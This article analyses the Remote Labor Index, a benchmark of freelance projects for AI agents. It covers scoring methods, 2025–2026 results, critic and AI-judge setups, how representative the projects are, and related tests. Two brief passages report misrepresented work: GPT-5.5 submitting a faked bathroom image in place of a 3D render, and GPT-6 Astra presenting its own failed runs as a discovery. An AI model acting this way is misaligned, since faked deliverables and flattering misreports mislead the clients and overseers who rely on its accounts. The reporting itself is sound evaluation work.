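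Mazeika and colleagues plot autoflation on a graph without giving exact numbers in the text, but their other figures set upper and lower bounds on it. The 2025 runs, including GPT-5's second one, earned $6,626 in total, so the price of the $143,991 collection could not have fallen by more than 4.6%, even if no two agents completed the same project. Manus's successes alone would lower the price by at least 1%, since no attempt cost more than $30.

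The formula leaves out the $6 that the agent in the example wasted on the video and the cost of finding which attempts succeeded, which matters a great deal when most fail. At $2.34 each, attempts at all 240 projects would cost about $560. Checking each attempt for 11.4 minutes would take one person about 46 hours and cost roughly $1,000 at $22 an hour. The client would therefore spend about $1,560 to get $1,720 worth of finished work from Manus, and would still have to hire freelancers for the other 234 projects.

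Scale AI lists a related measure, cost savings, which averages the percentage saved on each project. In the example, it would be about 33% if the sound clip counts as a 0% saving. A $20 project affects this average as much as a $20,000 one, so the two measures can differ widely.

The last measure is an Elo score, a rating best known from chess. Judges compare two agents' attempts at the same project and decide which is closer to something a client would accept. If both are acceptable, they choose the better one. The human standard is fixed at 1,000 points, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. Unlike the automation rate, the Elo score separates failed attempts by quality, so an agent whose floor plan has one wrong wall can rank above one that delivers an empty file.

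Judges disagreed more about these comparisons. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They rarely chose opposite winners, doing so 5.9% of the time. In most disagreements, one judge chose a winner and another chose a tie.

### The 2025 scores

The published rates correspond to these numbers of projects out of 240:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Elo |
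|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | 468 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | 411 |

The agents made 1,440 attempts in total, and 25 passed. Mazeika and colleagues list the same dollar figure, $858, for Grok 4, which completed five projects, and for GPT-5's second run, which completed two. This could be a coincidence, or one of the figures could be a copying mistake.

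The agents completed so few projects that their ranking means little. A standard 95% confidence interval for Manus runs from about 1.2% to 5.3%, so its result is consistent with a true rate of half or twice its score. Scale AI does not publish confidence intervals for the automation rate.

Even the gap between first and last place, six completed projects for Manus and two for Gemini, is weak evidence that one agent is better than the other. The case for Manus is strongest if it also completed both of Gemini's projects, which leaves four that only Manus completed. If the two agents were equally good, either would have been equally likely to be the one that completed each of those four, and one of them would complete all four by chance one time in eight.

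The Elo scores use more information because every comparison counts, including those between two failed attempts. Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini means judges would prefer its work about 64% of the time. But the judges compared each pair of agents on a median of only 25 projects.

Mazeika and colleagues write that newer models generally ranked higher by Elo, which they consider a sign of steady improvement. The pattern is weak among these six. The two newest models, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, came fifth and fourth, while Manus came first with work that was mostly older than either of them. The improvement became much clearer the following year.

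### Why attempts failed, and what succeeded

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four types of failure. An attempt could have several, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| Problem | Share of attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes, or a robotic voice-over |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of 8 minutes |
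| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file, or one in the wrong format |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes its appearance from one view to the next |

Incomplete work and unusable files are the easiest failures to prevent, because a simple program could compare a video's length with the brief or check that every requested file exists and opens. At most 53% of the attempts had either problem. The rest, at least 47%, were complete, working sets of files that weren't good enough or didn't match, which no simple check would have caught.

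The researchers attribute many failures to agents being unable to check their own work, especially when checking requires looking, listening or trying something out. An agent can search its code for a missing bracket much more easily than it can tell whether a building looks right from the garden.

Agents succeeded mostly on audio and image projects. They matched or beat the professionals on several sound-editing projects and on some advertisements and logos. They also did well at writing reports, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts. Most of these projects depend largely on processing text, writing code or generating a single image or sound, tasks that AI models already did well.

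The agents successfully completed at most 25 different projects, and fewer if two agents completed the same one. These are enough to identify some work that AI could do, but too few to estimate a success rate for each trade.

### The scores in 2026

For several months, newer models did slightly better at best. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 9 projects and Opus 4.6 completed 10. Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed 3, fewer than several older systems. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* cites this result as evidence that newer models don't always score higher.

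In June 2026 the record was still 4.17%. In 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026), Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher and one of the index's lead authors, said that agents could do parts of a job but could not reliably finish it. They had trouble understanding the brief, producing every component and combining them into a coherent result. Sehwag did not expect their abilities to improve quickly.

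AI agents improved within weeks. In July, the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models, the best of which scored nearly four times the previous record. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another model. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that it scored 41.3% on the index, citing Anthropic's published comparisons.

| Agent | Results available | Automation rate | Projects completed |
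|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | By June 2026 | 1.25% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | By June 2026 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | By June 2026 | 2.9% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | By June 2026 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By June 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
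| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The project counts are again converted from the published percentages. The November scores also seem to include the public projects, since 20.8% matches 50 projects out of 240 but no whole number of projects out of 230.

Fable 5's score changed shortly after publication. The Decoder reports that the researchers had evaluated Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. It had completed 35 of those (16.1%). If it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still the highest at the time. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the Center said that the missing projects were spread evenly over fields and levels of difficulty, so leaving them out should not have distorted the result much.

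By the end of July, the Center for AI Safety was using a completion rate of 15.8% for Fable 5. That is consistent with 38 completed projects out of 240, which would mean that Fable 5 completed three of the remaining 22.

These differences are easier to trust than the ones from 2025. Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance less than about 3% of the time, even if they had no successes in common. The 95% interval for Fable 5.2 is about 35% to 48%, far above any of the July scores. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 differ by only one project, so neither is clearly better.

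The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year, which is about four doublings. Hinchcliffe estimates that it doubled roughly every three months, but warns against projecting that pace forward because the score has an upper limit. It could double only once more before reaching it.

### Better models and better conditions

The agents of July 2026 worked under very different conditions from those of 2025:

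| | 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | One hour by default in the computer-use scaffold | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Little relevant software installed | More than 30 professional applications |
| Scaffold | The company's own product, OpenHands or Scale AI's scaffold | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with computer use added |
| Checking | By the agent itself, if at all | By a second AI agent acting as a critic |

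Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent for software developers, and Codex CLI is OpenAI's. The Center for AI Safety chose them because people already use the models through these agents for real work. It set each model to reason at length and provided a powerful graphics processor for projects that needed one, such as those with a lot of 3D rendering.

The most interesting change is probably the critic, which opens the first agent's finished files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The first agent then makes corrections, and this repeats until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. For example, if a brief asks for five videos and the folder contains four, the critic can send the work back. The Center found that this improved the results, but its July update doesn't give scores for the same model with and without the critic.

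That update also has no score for an old model under the new conditions, which would be the simplest way to separate the two causes. The existing scores allow only rough comparisons.

The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that more time and software were not enough on their own. According to Brand and Burnham, the researchers had installed more software and considerably extended the time limit before testing it, but it completed only 9 projects. Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model, had completed 5 under the original conditions.

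Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects, up from 10 for Opus 4.6, but the scaffold changed along with the model. Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, while Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code with the critic. Either the new model or the new scaffold could account for most of the gain.

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are more directly comparable because both ran in Claude Code with a critic and the same time limit. Fable 5 had three times the budget, mainly because it costs more to run. The researchers set both limits high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them. Fable 5's lead of 18 projects is therefore probably due mostly to the model itself.

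Fable 5.2 completed 61 more projects than Fable 5, but the difference can't be credited entirely to the newer model unless both ran with the same tools, time and budget.

Scale AI puts results from all these setups in a single ranking. In late July its page still described the old $30 budget and the 2025 tools, although some of the agents listed had much more to work with. The difference between the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 scores on that page therefore reflects a change in working environment as well as a change in model.

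Better conditions can also reduce the savings from using AI. Judging by the rough price distribution, freelancers completed about four in ten projects for less than $150 each. If Fable 5 spent its full budget on one of those, it would cost more than the freelancer, and a success would add to the automation rate but not to autoflation. Most attempts presumably cost less than the limit, but the Center for AI Safety gives no average for 2026 to compare with the earlier $2.34.

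### Projects that took people longer

Researchers often describe a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can reliably complete, measured by how long they take humans. The measure works well in some areas, such as coding, where a longer task usually has more steps that can go wrong. If it works equally well for freelance projects, AI should complete the one-hour projects first and the 100-hour ones last.

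The Center for AI Safety applied the time-horizon model to the index and found that it fitted the results poorly. When the center grouped projects by how long a professional had taken to complete them, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

The time a project takes a person depends on its difficulty and on how slowly people draw, type or move a mouse, and only the difficulty is likely to matter much to an AI. An illustration might take an artist two days, mostly spent drawing, while an image generator makes one in under a minute. Music transcription, by contrast, is quick for a musician but hard for AI.

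The evidence for any one model is fairly limited. GPT-5.5 completed only 15 projects, so dividing them into four groups by length would leave about four successes in each. Errors in the professionals' reported hours would also tend to hide any relationship between length and success. The results make a steep fall in success as projects get longer unlikely, but a gentle one could go unnoticed.

Mixing trades could also hide a fall in the completion rate as projects get longer. Suppose agents complete many long illustration projects and few short music projects. Longer projects would then look easier overall, even if a long music project were harder than a short one. Testing this would require enough completed projects to compare long and short ones within the same trade. The July models completed too few, but Fable 5.2 completed 99, which might be enough.

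### Replacing the human judges

Each judgement takes a person 11.4 minutes, and two or three people judge each project, so evaluating one agent takes between 90 and 140 hours of human work. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an AI judge, an agent that opens both sets of files in the proper applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work.

The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness using four earlier agents: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human judges had accepted 3.3% of their work, so the researchers set a single threshold at which the AI judge accepted about the same share. They then used it on two newer models that it had not seen:

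| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (about 43) |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (about 45) |

Even if the AI judge accepted every project that people had accepted, at least 28 of its 43 acceptances for GPT-5.5 and at least 25 of its 45 for Opus 4.8 were wrong.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is a perfect match). The Center concludes that the judge is useful for comparing models but can't replace people for measuring how much work AI can complete. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval had a milder version of the same problem, agreeing with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

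The Center blames the AI judge's weakness at using professional software. For example, a judge would have to open the 3D file to tell that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was faked.

The critic may also have contributed to the overestimate. In the July tests, agents revised their work until another AI approved it, so they may have removed the faults an AI can detect and left those only a person would notice. If the four earlier agents worked without a critic, the researchers set the AI judge's threshold using work that had not been revised this way. Running the newer models without a critic and having both AI and human judges evaluate the results would show how much the critic contributed.

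## How well the projects stand for remote work

Mazeika and colleagues call the index "a highly representative and challenging sample of remote knowledge work". Scale AI wrote that each freelance project "represents a true distribution of complete, self-contained, economically valuable tasks". These descriptions suggest that an agent completing a tenth of the index should be able to do about a tenth of freelance work.

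The published evidence suggests that the projects take about as long as ordinary Upwork jobs and are more varied than the tasks in earlier tests of AI agents, but it does not show that they represent remote work as a whole. Their mix of trades differs a lot from the market's, and most of the differences probably made the AI agents' 2025 scores lower than they would have been on a representative sample of freelance jobs.

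### The comparison with Upwork

To find out how long Upwork jobs take, the researchers looked at 275 jobs completed by 60 randomly chosen freelancers. They report that the average time matches the index's mean of 28.9 hours.

The average length of the 275 jobs is not very precise, because a few very long jobs can change it a lot. If Upwork jobs vary in length as much as the projects do, their standard deviation is about 67 hours. Dividing that by the square root of 275 gives a standard error of 4 hours, so the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 hours. The real margin is probably wider, since the jobs come from only 60 people and a logo designer, for example, will contribute several similar jobs. The sample is large enough to distinguish an average of 29 hours from one of 10, but not from one of 25.

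The paper does not specify the contract type for the 275 jobs. The researchers needed the hours for each job, and Upwork logs time only on hourly contracts, so most of the jobs may have been hourly. If so, they probably included some ongoing work, which the researchers excluded from the index.

The work histories of the freelancers who sold their samples offer some evidence that the projects represent remote work. Dividing their average hours by their average number of jobs gives about 26 hours per job. Their pay matches less well, at about $260 per job compared with a mean of $633 for the projects. Mazeika and colleagues also collected earnings for the 275 jobs, but they report a match only for time.

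Whether the projects match remote work in length matters little for the scores, because agents do about as well on long projects as on short ones. The type of work matters much more, and the evidence that the projects match remote work in type is weaker.

The researchers had an AI model sort the briefs into three classes: software, research and writing, and everything else. They did the same for GDPval, and sorted HCAST, an earlier set of mostly software tasks, by hand. For Upwork, they gave the model only the names of the 64 categories, so Chemical Engineering counts as much as Web Development, however many clients hire for each. They concede that a count of actual jobs would show a larger share of software work.

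The "everything else" class also puts video editing together with bookkeeping and customer support, so two collections can match on this measure but have little in common. Upwork's own groups allow a clearer comparison. Two of them, "Design and Creative" and "Engineering and Architecture", contain 18 of the 64 categories, or 28%, but the largest trades from those two groups alone make up about 65% of the projects in the index.

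Mazeika and colleagues also list marketing among the fields with "substantial coverage", yet no category from Upwork's Sales and Marketing group appears in their final list. The index contains advertisements, but an agent only has to design them, not decide where to run them or check whether they led to sales.

A better comparison would use the number of jobs that clients post in each category. The researchers could then weight an agent's success rate in each category by that category's share of the market. The result would be rough, because the index has only a few projects in some categories, but it would show whether the overall score depends heavily on the mix of projects.

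### Work that AI could already do

The Remote Labor Index leaves out most kinds of writing, partly because AI could already do many of those jobs. This lowers the AI agents' scores, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate by how much.

An illustration with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the work left out makes up 20% of the market and AI can do half of it. Suppose also that the index perfectly represents the other 80%, where the best agent of 2025 completed 2.5% of projects. Its success rate across the whole market would be:

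0.80 × 2.5% + 0.20 × 50% = 2% + 10% = 12%

That is almost five times the published score, and most of it comes from work that the index does not contain. The same calculation with newer scores looks different:

| Best score on the index | Whole market, if AI can do 50% of the left-out work | Whole market, if AI can do 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | 12% | 20% |
| 15.8% (July 2026) | 23% | 31% |
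| 41.3% (November 2026) | 43% | 51% |

As agents improve on the index, the work it leaves out makes less difference to the rate for the whole market. But that work could also affect how fast progress appears. If AI went from doing half of the left-out work in 2025 to 90% in 2026, the rate for the whole market would have risen about fourfold, from 12% to 51%, while the score on the index rose more than sixteenfold.

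Mazeika and colleagues reply that they never dropped a project from the remaining categories because a model could solve it. The index may still not represent the market, because clients who hire copywriters are as much a part of it as those who hire animators.

The disagreement is partly about what the test is for. Leaving out work that every model can do makes sense in a test meant to tell strong models from weak ones, but an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do has to count the easy projects too.

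"Remote Labor Index" warns in its limitations section that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at work the index leaves out. It doesn't discuss the opposite problem, which was probably more important in 2025, when agents with very low scores could do a good deal of the excluded work.

### Other ways the selection affects the score

Leaving out back-end, desktop and mobile development probably lowers the score as well, because models write code well. But clients often hire developers to change an existing system, where a small mistake can break something that used to work, so models that succeed with simple web pages may not succeed at this work.

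Software work would also help some agents more than others. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test of specialist work but describe it as bad at software engineering.

The large share of visual and audio projects also lowers the score. Brand and Burnham attribute the index's low scores partly to AI systems across the field handling images, sound and video less well than text. The audio and image projects that agents completed in 2025 were mainly things like sound effects or still advertisements, while animation, 3D modelling and architecture make up much more of the index.

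The lack of client contact makes the projects harder than the original jobs in some ways and easier in others. Unlike a human freelancer, the agent never has to work out what a vague client wants, calm down an unhappy one or cope with a change of plan halfway through.

A freelancer usually gets a chance to correct mistakes. The Washington Post gave the example of a playable web game that lacked the requested brewing theme, which one comment from the client might have been enough to fix. An agent could produce a new version within the hour and might get through several rounds of changes before a person had finished one. The ban on questions and revisions may therefore make the score too low for projects that are nearly right. It may also make the score too high for projects where working out the brief was the hard part.

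Freelancers chose which old samples to sell, for $41 on average, and their choices could have raised or lowered the score. The Remote Labor Index also kept only work that completed the job. The effect of this is more predictable, because it excluded projects where the freelancer missed the deadline, misunderstood the client or gave up, which left no suitable deliverable to buy.

The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that freelancers completed, which makes the human side of the comparison look perfect. An agent that completes 41.3% of the projects is compared with people who completed 100% of them, but a client who hires a freelancer today has no guarantee that the project will be completed. To compare agents and freelancers fairly, the researchers would have to give the same briefs to new freelancers and have the judges assess their work without knowing who made it.

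### How other tests find their tasks

Other tests avoid some of these problems and have different ones. Their results also measure different things, so the percentages in the last column are not directly comparable:

| Test | Where the tasks come from | Average human time | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly finished freelance work | 29 hours (median 11.5) | 41.3% of projects acceptable, November 2026 |
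| GDPval | Professionals write them for the test | 7 hours | 74% of comparisons won or tied, February 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers write them for the test | 2 hours | 30%, February 2026 |
| Epoch AI's staff trials | Work that its employees regularly do | Not given | 65% of requirements met, October 2026 |

GDPval's 1,320 tasks had an average of five contributors each. Its makers timed experts doing the tasks, which is more reliable than asking freelancers to remember how long their work took. But Brand and Burnham consider the Remote Labor Index's tasks more realistic because they come from real projects.

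More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research and depend on the live web, so some become outdated. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are set at a time that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier once that period is over. The index's visual projects mostly avoid this problem, since work such as a tree-care advertisement does not depend on recent events.

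APEX-Agents has 480 tasks. In one, the agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, using a file system that also contains another client's papers. The tasks are short, but Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time can cost more than the average project in the Remote Labor Index.

In February 2026 the best score on the index was 4%, far below the best scores on the other two tests. Brand and Burnham thought the score was low partly because the projects take people longer and partly because they involve visual work, and they expected the index to take the longest to reach its ceiling. The visual work is probably the better explanation, since agents do not do worse on the index's longer projects. The best score on the index has since risen tenfold, and the February results for the other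 tests are too old to show which test is now the hardest.

In GDPx, Kan and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to try to match the economy by choosing fields by their share of GDP or from the O\*NET database, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their 206 tasks come from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. A test like this may be good at tracking the most advanced models, but its average score doesn't show how much of today's work AI can do.

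The trials at Epoch AI come closest to ordinary employment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports trials in which AI models did tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and were graded by the standards used for employees. The models had to gather context and use the staff's tools instead of starting with a folder containing everything they needed.

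The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The index scores each project as all or nothing, so a model that meets 65% of the requirements could easily fail every project.

The mistakes were often errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to learn from, but its chart was too cluttered to read easily.

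In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard either. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, had completed 41.3% of the index, so a model can apparently finish many freelance projects without meeting the standard for an employee.

But Epoch's trials have a selection effect too. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that work. Both this choice and the index's exclusion of writing had practical reasons, but they leave each test without some of the work AI can do. Epoch's trials also cover only five kinds of task at one small research organisation.

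### Delegation and replacement

Brand and Burnham doubt that high scores on tests like the index would mean AI can replace whole jobs. They expect people to delegate more tasks to AI instead, as programmers have done with coding agents. A programmer who used to write a function by hand now describes it to an agent, then reads and tests the result, and so spends less time writing code and more time planning and checking.

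Every brief in the Remote Labor Index describes a job that someone has already separated from the rest of a business. For the apartment redesign, someone first had to decide to renovate, measure the rooms, and list the drawings a builder would need. An architect at a firm may spend much of the week on this kind of work, and would still have to do it even if AI drew every plan.

The distinction is less comforting for a freelancer, who sells self-contained projects. If a shop owner can give the brief for a Halloween advertisement to an AI and use the result, delegating that one task replaces the designer for the whole order.

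How often clients could use AI instead of hiring a freelancer depends on how much of the freelancer's work went into the brief. A client who can't read an official floor plan also can't write good instructions for an AI or notice that a wall is in the wrong place. Such a client might still hire a designer, who would then use the AI. The index can't show how common this is, because a professional wrote each brief and a trained judge evaluates the result.

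Brand and Burnham also question the tests' names, writing that there is far more remote labour than the index represents, just as GDPval leaves out many sources of GDP. Most remote workers have an employer, colleagues and ongoing duties, so even a perfect sample of Upwork projects would represent their work poorly.

### Changes in freelance demand

The market has also changed since the freelancers did the work. Most projects with known dates come from the five years before the study, so some were probably done before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

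Demand for freelance work was already shifting during those years. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT came out, posts for easily automated work fell by 21% relative to posts for work needing more manual skill.

A longer study found a smaller effect. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. The two studies define exposure differently, so their figures don't necessarily conflict.

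Siddiq and Zhang also found that a freelancer's education, work history and ratings had become less useful for predicting who gets hired, while the hourly rate had become more useful. Clients moved towards cheaper freelancers. If they now accept somewhat lower quality for a lower price, the index's human deliverables could be a stricter standard than today's market applies, because they reflect what clients expected several years ago.

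Small jobs make up much of the index, and they seem to be among those most affected by AI. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was clearly reducing business in contracts worth $500 or less. The median project in the index cost $200, and nearly three quarters cost $500 or less, based on the rough price curve. The index may therefore contain too many small jobs to represent what clients order now.

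Huxiu cites the data firm Vollna, which counted more than 2.2 million Upwork posts and found that posts fell in 11 of 12 main categories during 2025. They fell by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. Agents were still failing almost every project in the index when this decline began.

The index has no projects from Upwork's Writing or IT and Networking groups and only a few translations, which could explain part of the mismatch. Clients can also use a chatbot for part of a job and finish the rest themselves, which the automation rate doesn't count. Some of the decline may be unrelated to AI, since the whole market fell by 19.1% in the first half of 2026, while posts for beginners fell by 29.3%.

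Other work is growing. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, reported that demand was shifting, clients were combining skills in new ways and AI-related projects had larger budgets. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work for freelancers, but they also have unusually good data on what clients post.

Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related posts than for other posts in the same kind of work and the same month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but AI-related hourly jobs involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. These are associations in data up to April 2026 and do not show that adding AI to a project raises its budget.

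The index probably contains little of this newer work. Upwork has categories for AI & Machine Learning and for AI Apps & Integration, but neither is listed for the finished projects. A client who once ordered a product video might now want a system that produces a video for every item in the shop. That job would involve software, design and the client's own data, and would be hard to fit into a folder of input files.

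The old projects are still useful because people still need floor plans and product models, and because keeping the same projects lets researchers compare agents from different years. A consumer price index has the same difficulty with age. A fixed basket of goods is easy to compare over time but gradually stops resembling what people buy, so statisticians update the basket and overlap the old and new versions. The Remote Labor Index could do the same by adding recent projects and reporting the score on the original 240 separately.

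### The wage loss dashboard

The Center for AI Safety has used the index to support claims about employment as well as about AI's abilities. In July 2026 it launched a dashboard that estimates how much each US state loses in wages because of AI. The center says the index "anchors the automation conversation in real data" and cites the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%.

The estimate uses other data. The dashboard multiplies the number of job cuts that companies attribute to AI by the workers' average salary, then divides the lost wages by the population. For example, suppose companies in a state of 6 million people attribute 2,000 job cuts to AI, and the workers earned an average of $90,000. The lost wages would be $180 million a year, or $30 per resident.

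The Center does not list the index among the inputs. If the index was not an input, replacing 15.8% with the newer score of 41.3% would leave the $30 unchanged. The projects support only the background claim that AI is getting better at some kinds of paid digital work.

The projects support that claim fairly well, but they are a poor guide to the layoffs. The Center's example of a lost job is a software engineer earning $90,000 or more, while the index leaves out much of software development and all salaried work. Freelancers do the work that most resembles the projects, but the dashboard misses them because a freelancer who gets fewer orders doesn't appear in a company's layoff figures.

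The layoff figures are also uncertain. The Center cites more than 100,000 US job cuts in the first half of 2026 that companies directly attributed to AI. The true number could be higher, because some companies don't give a reason, or lower, because blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales. The Center acknowledges that the dashboard ignores jobs that AI creates, productivity gains and workers who find other jobs. The dashboard estimates the wages lost from certain jobs, not AI's overall effect on pay.

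CBS News' *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs* reported in June 2026 that the state's first results showed no rise in unemployment claims from occupations highly exposed to AI. This doesn't disprove the companies' reports, since laid-off workers may find new jobs quickly and an increase at a few firms can be too small to notice in a statewide total. The figures would also miss most freelancers, who usually can't claim unemployment benefits.

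To connect the index to lost pay, the Center would need to know how many people earn their living from this kind of project and how much of this work clients have stopped ordering. Upwork's records of job posts and payments, broken down by trade and price, would match the 240 projects much more closely than layoff announcements do.
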